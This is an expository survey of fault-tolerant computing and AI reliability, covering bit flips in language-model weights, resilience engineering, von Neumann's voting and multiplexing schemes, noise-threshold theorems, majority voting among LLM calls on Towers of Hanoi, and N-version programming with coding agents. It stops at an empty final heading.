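# Resilience engineering and biological models for fault-tolerant AI

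## Faults, redundancy, resilience and self-repair

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep giving correct service when some of its parts are faulty. Living things have a good deal of it. Cells die all the time without noticeable effect, wounds close, and some people regain speech or movement after a stroke. Computers have it where engineers have built it in. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) have looked for ways to do this in biology and in resilience engineering, which studies how people and machines together cope with events they did not plan for. Each field has its own vocabulary, and some words have different meanings in different fields, so this section begins with definitions.

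### A flipped bit

Most of these AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored "weights", adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

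Weights are stored in memory as bits, which can flip. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) names high-energy particles and decaying silicon as causes. Suppose one bit in one weight flips while a language model is working out a sum for a user. The weight's wrong value is a fault, a defect in a part. The layer that uses the weight then computes wrong numbers and passes them to later layers. These numbers are an error, a wrong internal state. If the disturbance is large enough, the model picks a wrong token, which goes back in as input and makes the following tokens drift as well. A failure is wrong service that a user sees, so it occurs only when the user reads the wrong answer.

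*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. (Hardware engineers call a bit flip a "soft error", but in these terms it is a fault.) Many errors never become failures, because the computation overwrites the wrong value or never needs it. Huang and colleagues found some self-correction in the early layers of language models, but faults did more harm when they struck as the model read the prompt or produced its first token. When a part fails, its failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. This matters for agents, which are language models that act in steps through tools such as a web browser or a program runner, alone or with other agents. A wrong sum is a failure of the model and a fault in the agent that then spends money based on it.

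The rate of bit flips affects the kind of errors a language model makes. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, simulated random flips in the weights of small language models, with roughly one to eight billion weights, as they solved competition mathematics and programming problems. The rates ranged from one bit in a trillion to one in ten thousand. At the low end, which includes the rates the paper cites for error-corrected data-centre memory, most of the corrupted answers were fluent and grammatical but had flawed reasoning. At the high end, the output collapsed into malformed tokens. In programming the change was abrupt, and above about one flip per billion bits every corrupted output was malformed. These results are shares of the corrupted answers, so they don't measure how often corruption occurs. The fluent errors that predominate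 at low rates are harder for a reader to notice than malformed output.

Bit flips also affect systems outside AI. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without any command and lost altitude before the autopilot recovered. *Single Event Upset*, a note from Belgium's solar-monitoring centre (SIDC), identifies a bit flip caused by a high-energy particle as the most likely trigger. A month later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt flight-control data and asked operators to install protection on around 6,000 aircraft, by SIDC's count.

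### Tolerating a fault and repairing it

Avižienis and colleagues describe fault tolerance as detecting an error and then recovering from it. A computer can recover by returning to a saved state, moving to a new state without the error, or holding enough spare information to mask the error. Detection can go wrong if the detector misses a failure or raises a false alarm.

They distinguish fault tolerance from maintenance, which needs an outside agent such as a technician. Under this distinction, self-repair means that the damaged system restores its own function. They acknowledge that what counts as self-repair depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A server that needs a technician does not repair itself, but a data centre that includes its technicians arguably does. Comparisons with organisms often overlook this, since a body contains its own repair mechanisms and most machines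 do not.

### Two engines, or sails and oars

Redundancy means having several identical parts that can do the same job. Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues (2010) give the example of a boat with two engines in *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system. If each engine has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given trip, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. With a third engine, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a million. But if a tenth of each engine's failures come from dirty fuel in a shared tank, dirty fuel will strand the boat once in 1,000 trips, however many engines use that tank.

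In a common-mode failure, supposedly independent parts fail together from a shared cause. Identical copies are a reasonable defence against physical faults, which tend to affect one component at a time, but not against a design flaw, which every copy contains. Avižienis and colleagues recommend separately designed versions to protect against design flaws. Comparing two copies of the same language model could expose a flipped bit in either one, but not a mistake that both had learned in training. Redundancy can also hide the fact that no backup remains. If a boat's second engine takes over so smoothly that nobody notices the first has failed, one more engine failure will leave the boat adrift.

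Biologists use the term degeneracy, which implies no decline, for systems whose parts differ in structure but can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. A boat with sails and oars is an example. Both move the boat on a breezy day, but only the oars work in a calm, and the sails are far better on a long crossing. Something that disables one will often leave the other working. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, stresses this conditional overlap. Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, mention that people can convey one message by voice, text or gesture. *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated networks of neurons that produce the same rhythm of firing with quite different ion channels and synapses.

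Whitacre argues that engineers do not use degeneracy everywhere, even if it protects against shared causes of failure, because it makes systems harder to plan. Designers prefer parts with a single function because cause and effect are then easy to trace, while parts with overlapping functions interact in ways that are hard to predict. His wider theory, that degeneracy underlies much of biological robustness, is a hypothesis with some support from simulations.

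### Robustness and resilience

All of this concerns faults that a designer can foresee. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, defines robustness as the ability to withstand disturbances that someone anticipated and designed for, and resilience as the ability to adapt when a disturbance falls outside the design. In an interview, Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), he gives the example of NASA's Mission Control. Its staff constantly rehearsed particular anomalies that they did not expect to meet in flight, to practise teamwork for failures that nobody had thought of.

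Memory with an error-correcting code is robust against a single flipped bit, because the code stores extra bits from which the hardware can work out the original value. The code does not help against, say, a batch of processors that miscalculate only when hot. Resilience there would depend on operators who notice the odd results, take the machines out of service and write a new test. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods uses the term graceful extensibility for a system's ability to stretch its capacity in this way when surprise pushes it past its limits. The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at the boundary. Woods (2018) insists in *Resilience is a Verb* that the ability has to be in place before the surprise.

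Other writers use "resilience" more loosely. Wen and colleagues, for instance, define a language model's resilience as its ability to maintain performance as bit flips increase, which is robustness in Woods's terms. This looser usage is common in computing, where calling an AI system resilient usually means that it passed a test against damage its designers had chosen in advance.

Resilience engineering came out of accident investigations. According to *Safety-II in Practice*, the term's first noted use was in a presentation Woods gave to NASA in 2000, after a series of space exploration accidents. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. Woods contributed to the investigation board's work, and in *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) he likens its report to an earlier one on failed Mars missions. In both cases, pressure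 to be "faster, better, cheaper" and poor feedback about shrinking safety margins led managers to accept riskier and riskier decisions without meaning to. He treats Columbia as a late sign of an organisation that had become brittle over time, and considers the search for a single human error a distraction. Researchers held the first meeting on resilience engineering in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004.

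The field has since spread to aviation, hospitals and shipping. Its evidence consists largely of case studies, and its best-known models have less empirical support than their popularity suggests. In *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the field's first twenty years, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) report that Erik Hollnagel, another founder, based his widely used list of four abilities (to anticipate, monitor, respond and learn) on pragmatic reasoning, not data. They also note that health care, one of the most enthusiastic adopters, still needs validated frameworks.

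### Immune systems and brains

The immune system defends the body in two ways. Innate defence is present from birth and reacts to features that many microbes share. According to Tieri and colleagues, one family of ten human receptors can together detect most if not all microbes. Adaptive defence develops over a lifetime and relies on white blood cells whose receptors differ from one line of cells to the next. The lines that happen to match an invader multiply, and some of their cells survive as immune memory. The body then responds faster and more strongly if it meets the same microbe again, which is why vaccination works. When the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, it causes autoimmune disease. In type 1 diabetes, for example, immune cells destroy the cells that make insulin. Designers of immune-inspired computer defences often liken a false alarm to autoimmunity.

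Neuroplasticity is the brain's capacity to change through experience. Connections between nerve cells strengthen, weaken, form and disappear, and after an injury the surviving regions can sometimes take over part of the lost function. The counterpart in an artificial network is its ability to keep changing its weights through learning. The comparison is weaker for most deployed language models, because their weights stay fixed unless the developers train them further, while a brain uses the same tissue to learn and work at the same time.

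### How close an analogy is

Engineers who take inspiration from biology borrow from it to very different degrees. Some copy the mechanism by which an organism does something. Darwin X, a robot that Krichmar and Hwu describe, navigated using an extensive simulation of the hippocampus, a brain region that rats need to navigate. When the experimenters disabled one or more of the robot's senses, its behaviour and the activity of its simulated "place cells" remained stable.

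Others borrow a biological principle without copying the machinery behind it. Krichmar and Hwu also describe a soccer robot, built on a Segway scooter, that was too slow to stop a moving ball. After much trial and error, its builders fastened plastic tubing around it like a hula hoop, and the tubing trapped the ball. Human players cushion a ball in much the same way, using soft, well-angled parts of the body.

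Software engineering sometimes borrows only the name of a biological process. Programmers use the term "software ageing" when a long-running program slows down because of unreleased memory, locked files and accumulated rounding errors, and "rejuvenation" when they clear these away, often with a restart. These processes don't resemble what happens in an ageing cell.

How strongly biology supports a design depends on whether engineers copied a mechanism, borrowed a principle or used only a name. If they copied the mechanism faithfully, its success in animals is some reason to expect success in the machine. If they borrowed only the principle, the design needs fresh tests because it carries out the principle in a new way. If they borrowed only the name, the biology is no evidence that the design will work.

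### Five questions

An analogy may hold for how a system detects damage but fail for how it recovers, so it helps to examine the parts of a case separately before judging it. Five questions cover most of what needs checking, and all five are fairly easy to answer for a flipped bit.

1. What fails? Here it is a single memory cell. In other cases it may be a robot's leg, an agent, or a whole organisation.
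2. How does the fault come to notice? Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the two copies, and adding checksums (short numbers that change when the data change) to the more vulnerable layers.
3. What carries out the repair? A program can reload the damaged weight from disk. If a technician has to do it, this is maintenance and not self-repair.
4. Where does the spare capacity come from? From the copy on disk and the extra computing time, both of which someone paid for before anything broke.
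5. What decides that the repair is good? The reloaded weight matches the stored original, bit for bit. A healed wound has no stored original to match, and neither does a network that has relearned a task after damage, so the standard has to come from somewhere else.

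## Von Neumann's reliable machines from unreliable parts

In January 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann gave five lectures at the California Institute of Technology on building reliable machines from parts that sometimes give the wrong answer. They appeared in print in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. The problem applied to computers, which then ran on unreliable vacuum tubes, and to brains, whose nerve cells also misfire.

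Von Neumann's parts are switches with a few inputs and one output, each on or off. Engineers now call them gates. He called them neurons, but warned that they resemble animal neurons only superficially. On each use, a gate gives the opposite of its correct output with a fixed probability e, independently of its earlier uses and of the other gates. A gate that fails once may well work on its next use.

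### Three copies and a vote

The simplest remedy is to run the same calculation on three identical machines and feed the results into a majority gate, whose output matches at least two of its three inputs. Suppose each machine is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3h²(1 − h), and all three with probability h³, so at least two are wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³.

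The majority gate can also fail. The final answer is wrong if most copies are wrong and the gate works, which has probability (1 − e)(3h² − 2h³), or if most copies are right and the gate fails, which has probability e(1 − 3h² + 2h³). The sum is

new error = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³)

If each of the three copies is wrong 10% of the time and the gate 1% of the time, the vote brings the error down to 3.7%. A further vote among three such groups, nine machines in all, brings it to 1.4%. More rounds bring it close to 1.03% but no lower, because nothing corrects the last gate's mistakes.

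Voting helps only if e is below 1/6. Suppose the copies are barely better than a coin toss, so that h = 1/2 − d for some small d. Putting this into the formula shows that the vote multiplies the advantage d by 3/2, while the gate's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2e. The advantage grows only if 3/2 × (1 − 2e) is more than 1, which means e is less than 1/6. If e is above 1/6, each round of voting brings the answer closer to a coin toss, however good the copies were at the start.

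A vote compares signals that should agree, but most gates in a computer combine signals that can correctly differ, so one wrong input can make the output wrong. If each input to a three-input gate is wrong with probability h and the gate itself fails with probability e, the output can be wrong with probability up to e + 3h. Von Neumann therefore put a vote before each computing step, and found that voting can offset this added error only if e is below 0.73%. To hold the final error at 2%, e can be at most 0.41%.

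This method needs too many parts to be practical. Each step requires three copies of everything before it, so the number of parts triples with every step. A calculation 160 steps deep, which von Neumann did not consider excessive, would take about 3¹⁶⁰ parts, or roughly 2 × 10⁷⁶, which is more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of lines

His second method, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of N lines that all carry the same message. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. A gate misfiring is a fault, the wrong value it puts on a line is an error, and a final output between the two levels is a failure. Because the output is also a bundle, no single final gate limits the reliability of the whole machine.

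Von Neumann did his calculations for machines made entirely of NAND gates, which are off only when both inputs are on and can be combined to compute any logical function. In the multiplexed machine, two kinds of "organ" replace each gate.

The executive organ does the computing with N NAND gates side by side, each taking one line from each of the two input bundles. Suppose both bundles carry "yes" with 93% of their lines on, the minimum the rules allow. The output should be "no", but only 0.93 × 0.93, or 86.5%, of the gates receive two "on" signals. The other 13.5% wrongly switch their output lines on. This error rate is roughly the sum of the two inputs' error rates, and it puts the output bundle in the malfunction zone.

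The restoring organ brings the fraction of wrong lines back down. It splits every line in two, shuffles the copies and sends them in pairs through another N NAND gates. This inverts the message, so the organ repeats the process to invert it back. If a fraction a of the lines is on at the start, a fraction 2a² − a⁴ is on at the end. In the example, 13.5% falls to 3.6%, safely below 7%. Any fraction under 61.8% moves towards zero, and any fraction above it moves towards one.

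These figures assume perfect gates. If each gate fails 0.5% of the time, von Neumann's formulas give 5.2% instead of 3.6%, which still leaves some margin for chance variation. At 1.07%, the result is 7.0%, which leaves no margin, and this is why his limit on the error rate of a part is 0.0107. No bundle is large enough to make up for a higher error rate. Below the limit, the risk of malfunction falls almost exponentially as the bundle grows, because the share of wrong lines in a large bundle is rarely far from its average.

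The shuffle, which von Neumann called a random permutation, matters because two copies of one line are always in the same state, so a gate that received both would have nothing to compare. The danger is greater in a circuit with feedback, where without the shuffle a signal could keep returning to the gate it came from. The bundle would then amount to N separate circuits, each as unreliable as one alone. Von Neumann thought that most complicated permutations would work, and proposed one without proving that it did. PRISM's *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study for a program that checks probabilistic systems, found that an earlier analysis had wrongly modelled the shuffle as random draws in which the same line could be picked twice. The mistake changed the estimated reliability for bundles of 20 to 60 lines, though the difference shrinks in larger bundles.

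### A computer and a brain

Von Neumann tabulated the chance that a multiplexed gate malfunctions in one operation, for parts that fail 0.5% of the time. The editor of a 2010 edition found a mistake in the formula printed with the table and added recalculated values.

| Lines in a bundle | Von Neumann's value | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
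| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.52 × 10⁻²³ |

Von Neumann's first example is a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds, that is meant to average one error every 8 hours. The tubes operate about 1.4 × 10¹³ times in that period, so the chance of malfunction per operation must be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. He interpolated in his own column to get bundles of 14,000 lines, while the recalculated column gives about 14,300. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

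Von Neumann's second example is a human brain. He assumed 10¹³ basic units (10¹⁰ neurons, plus an allowance for smaller parts that might act independently), each active 10 times a second. Because serious errors are not ordinarily observed, he allowed one every 10,000 years. That is 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations per error, which requires bundles of about 28,000 lines, again using his original column. The recalculated values give about 28,800. If the brain's existing units already include all the copies, there are fewer independent operations and the figure falls to 23,000. Allowing an error every six months lowers it further, but only to 19,000.

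The bundle size changes so little because it grows with the logarithm of the number of operations. Multiplexing still replaces every gate with 3N gates, where N is the bundle size, so a machine with 2,500 gates would need about 105 million. Von Neumann called this impractical for the technology of his time. Judging by size alone, he considered it not unreasonable for a nervous system, whose components are much smaller.

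### His doubts, and McCulloch's

Von Neumann did not conclude that brains use multiplexing. He wrote that the scheme follows "too slavishly" a fixed plan taken from mathematical logic, while nervous systems seem more flexible. Nervous systems mix on-off signals with chemical processes that vary continuously, and nerve fibres appear to convey a quantity by the frequency of their pulses. They also seem to need far fewer steps than a computer for problems of similar complexity. He saw some resemblance, since nerves are bundles of fibres and certain pools of neurons might act as restoring organs. But the method came from engineering and statistics, and was only a possible explanation of the brain. We could therefore learn little about biology from multiplexing's success in machines, nor is the brain's reliability evidence for multiplexing.

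He also called it unrealistic to give every part the same constant error rate. A real gate may fail more often with some inputs than with others, its condition may change over time, and it may differ from other gates. The assumption that parts fail independently matters even more. If a common-mode failure, such as a dip in the power supply, disrupted a whole bundle once in a billion operations, the computer in his first example would fail more than 10,000 times as often as its specification allows, whatever the size of its bundles. Language models that answer the same question are also prone to failing together.

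Von Neumann used the idealised neurons that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had introduced in a 1943 paper. McCulloch writes in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was "unhappy with his findings" because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain, and far too many of them. He asked McCulloch to take up the problem.

McCulloch later blamed three of von Neumann's assumptions: that all neurons compute the same logical function, that each has only two inputs, and that errors appear on the output regardless of what the neuron is computing. The two-input limit especially increased the number of neurons needed. By McCulloch's figures, neurons that err once in 200 times must be grouped in ranks of 5,000 to bring the error down to about one in a million. (Von Neumann's table gives four to six in a million.) Leo Verbeek, a collaborator,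 connected every input line to every neuron in the rank and needed only 10 neurons. The comparison assumes that a neuron with many inputs errs no more often than one with two.

Connecting everything to everything still amounts to repeating a message until it gets through. Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd borrowed a better method from communication theory, in which each rank of neurons decodes the message it receives, computes, and encodes the result for the next rank. This needs much less redundancy but denser wiring. It also spreads each function over many neurons, so nobody can identify what any single neuron is for.

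### How much noise a computer can stand

Von Neumann's limits of 0.0073 and 0.0107 apply to his own constructions, and other designs can tolerate more. Later theorists looked for the highest error rate that any design could tolerate. They had the most success with formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate, so the wiring forms a tree.

Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the limit for gates with three inputs is exactly 1/6, the figure von Neumann had found for voting. Their argument follows a single input through the tree. When e is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves information about that input better than a majority gate does, and even majority gates lose some of it at each layer. If a function has enough inputs, at least one must be many layers away from the output,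 so almost none of its influence reaches the output.

For error rates below 1/6, Hajek and Weller showed how to build a working formula, but only from gates that are "reliably unreliable", failing at a constant, precisely known rate. The design relies on errors cancelling each other in known proportions. Evans and Pippenger (1998), whose paper has the same title, warn that improving the gates in such a design can make some answers less reliable. If the designer knows only a maximum error rate, Hajek and Weller could place the highest tolerable rate only between 8.4% and 16.7%. Von Neumann's worry about constant error rates therefore applies to these theorems as well.

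For formulas made of two-input NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger proved that the exact limit on the gate error rate is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. This is about eight times von Neumann's 1.07%, but they caution that the two figures are not strictly comparable because he considered general circuits and bundles of wires. Unger (2007) showed in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that adding other two-input gates does not raise the limit, even when the inputs are free of errors.

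Less is known about general circuits, where one gate's output can go to several others. *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) sets out a proof by Evans and Schulman that gates with k inputs cannot compute reliably if e is above 1/2 − 1/(2√k). For two inputs this is 14.6%, so the true limit is between 8.9% and 14.6%. Unger conjectured that it is 8.9%. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) extends this kind of bound to gates whose signals take more than two values.

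In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalls trying to prove, with von Neumann as a consultant, that a reliable computer could be built from units that are right barely more than half the time. The bound rules this out if the voting units are just as unreliable and have a fixed number of inputs.

Copying units without restoring their signals tolerates only failure rates far below these limits. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) copies every unit and connection in a network whose units take up to 256 inputs, without adding restoring stages. The enlarged network gives reliable results when units fail less than 0.072% of the time. Above about 0.2%, some units become almost certain to be wrong as the number of copies grows.

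### Neurons with continuous signals

All these theorems concern gates whose output is either right or wrong. A neuron's output can also be slightly off, and repetition corrects this poorly because averaging N neurons reduces the noise only by a factor of √N. Using 100 times as many neurons makes the signal only 10 times as precise. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) used a better code, found in the grid cells of mammals, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around.

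Each group of grid cells has its own spacing and records only where the animal is within one interval, as a minute hand shows the minutes but not the hour. Several groups with different spacings together identify one location. Even if each reading is slightly wrong, the location that best fits all of them is usually the right one. Zlokapa and colleagues altered this code so that a network made only of noisy neurons can compute with encoded values and correct them as it goes. They proved that such a network can be as reliable as desired if the noise and the rate of connection failures are both below certain thresholds.

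They estimate that real neurons are below the thresholds. With 10 spacings, each repeated 3,000 times, the simulated network tolerated noise of about 1.4 and the failure of 70% of connections, compared with biological values of about 0.5 and 50%. The design still needs thousands of copies, though they cite evidence that the cortex has that many. Because grid codes exist in animals, this design is more closely based on biology than multiplexing was. Experiments have yet to test whether brains also compute with grid codes in this way.

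### Arrays that restore their own organisation

Von Neumann allowed for faulty gates but assumed perfect wiring. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, objected that the shuffles need an intricate pattern of connections, which becomes impossible to build with short wires as the machine grows, and long wires are more likely to fail. He instead studied cellular automata, which are arrays of identical cells that repeatedly update by the same rule, each based on its own state and those of its neighbours. The wiring is simple, but the array has to correct errors using only local information.

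Majority voting among neighbours does not work in a single row of cells. Suppose every cell should be 0 and errors have produced a run of ten 1s. Inside the run, all the neighbours agree, and noise moves the ends of the run back and forth at random. The run may last a very long time while new runs appear.

A two-dimensional grid makes the problem easier. Under Andrei Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. Wrong cells on the north-eastern edge of a patch have correct neighbours to the north and east, so they change back, and the patch shrinks at a steady rate even if the noise favours wrong values. Gács (2023) reports in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* that simulations suggest the rule works for error rates up to about 6%. Gács and John Reif used the rule to design a reliable three-dimensional computer. Their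 design replaces each cell of a one-dimensional machine with a plane of copies, which Toom's rule keeps in agreement.

Gács proved that a single row of cells can preserve information indefinitely even if every cell is liable to errors, which many researchers had believed impossible. In his design, cells form blocks, and each block simulates one cell of a similar but more reliable array. Those simulated cells form blocks in turn, and so on, with each level correcting larger clusters of errors than the one below. Because the blocks exist only as patterns in the cells' states, errors can destroy them too, so the rule has to keep rebuilding the organisation that does the correcting. The design is very complex and its cells need a very large number of states. In 2023 Gács still considered finding a simpler example an open challenge.

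Reducing the noise can make such arrays less reliable. Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025), in *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity*, built on Gács's result to design an array that loses all trace of its starting state at very low noise, preserves some of it at slightly higher noise, and loses it again at extreme noise. Although they designed it to behave this way, it means that a successful test at one error rate does not guarantee success at a lower one.

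Gács's proof covers only momentary errors, after which a cell follows its rule again. He acknowledged that permanent failures may matter more in practice and that nobody had studied them in the same generality. A cell that fails permanently needs a different remedy, such as a circuit that reconfigures itself to work around the damage.

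## Voting among language models

Von Neumann's vote among copies can also improve a language model's answers. The model picks each token partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. Asking the question several times and taking the most common answer treats each model call as a copy, and the calculation again assumes that errors are independent.

### A million moves without an error

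Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In 2025, leading models that had to produce the whole solution at once failed beyond about six disks. That November, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) described MAKER, a system that made all 1,048,575 moves correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

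MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It leaves out older moves because they might confuse the model. The reply must give one move and the resulting position. MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

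The chance of success follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, after n wrong votes and n + k right ones. Its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. If every right vote in it were wrong and every wrong vote right, the rival would end k ahead, and the probability would be pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever n is. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), and it wins all s steps with probability

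(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

Without voting, a model that is right 99.8% of the time would make about 2,100 mistakes in 1,048,575 moves. With k = 2, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about 4 in a million per move, but the full run would still average 4.2 wrong decisions and have only a 1.5% chance of finishing without one. With k = 3, the chance falls to about 8 in a billion per move, and the full run succeeds 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3.

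The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At the same accuracy, a task a thousand times longer would have a 98% chance of success with k = 4. A model that is right only 90% of the time would need k = 8 for the original puzzle. Von Neumann's first scheme tripled the number of parts at every step, but MAKER settles each step before it starts the next, so the votes needed for each step add up instead of multiplying. Ordinary software counts the votes and errs so rarely that von Neumann's problem of an unreliable final gate doesn't arise.

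The formula assumes that repeated calls are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step had an error in both runs. This is consistent with independence, since at an error rate of 0.2%, independent runs would share only 0.04 errors on average. The result rules out strong correlation, but a sample of 10,000 could easily miss a few difficult steps among a million.

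The full run did contain steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would be at most one or two such steps, but there were many more when the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these replies removed some of the shared errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model decided that a disk lying under another could move, identified three different moves as the only legal one, and repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

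### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

In the prompt, the researchers told the models to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the remaining turns to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. They acknowledge that a few lines of code could follow the same strategy. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, not whether they can find one. In a preliminary experiment, they also had agents vote on how to split up multiplication problems. That system solved all the five-digit problems in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

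Voting lowers accuracy on a step where p is below one half. If the model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10. One such step is enough to ruin a run of any length, because MAKER never revisits an earlier decision.

The hardest step in the Hanoi run, number 10,241, took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some replies the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one. It then moved disk 13 onto a peg where disk 2 was on top. The model added disk 13 at the start of the list in some of these replies and at the end in others, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes. If the model had put the disk in the same place each time, the vote would have been closer.

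Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row. With one move per call, OpenAI's o4-mini could not reliably get past n = 11, which takes only 143 moves, and voting did not solve the problem. The model made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. When its votes disagreed, they had the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then tallied the moves these plans implied for the current step. This got o4-mini to n = 13. They also found that different models have trouble with mostly different steps, so a mixed group might do better than one model voting with itself.

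### Separately written programs

Software engineers had the same hope for mixed groups decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to one specification, and a computer runs all of them and uses the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and stayed mostly in safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

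*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the main trial of a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the others were each right on more than 99% of inputs. But joint failures were much more common than independence predicts, and on some inputs eight versions failed together. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

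Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* by accusing them of inaccuracies. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in extremely reliable systems, where independence matters most. If two programs fail together once in a billion hours, for example, a tester would have to wait over 100,000 years on average to see it.

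Separate versions can be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, in which two programs run side by side and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. The crew can then land safely using backup procedures. This design detects errors but does not correct them, and it misses any mistake that both programs make.

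Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidates, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million-input trial, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent.

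Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which all versions share by design.

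Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. But one program caused 10,469 failures, more than half the total for all 48, and dropping it would have lowered the average for one program to 173. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, and on 419 at most. This suggests that most of them contained two programs with the same mistake, which outvoted the third.

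Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using twelve models, 224 contest problems and five languages. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain it would have achieved if failures were independent. When the same model wrote all five, the share was only 24%. Changing the prompt style made little difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a backup would be most useful.

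### The same wrong answer

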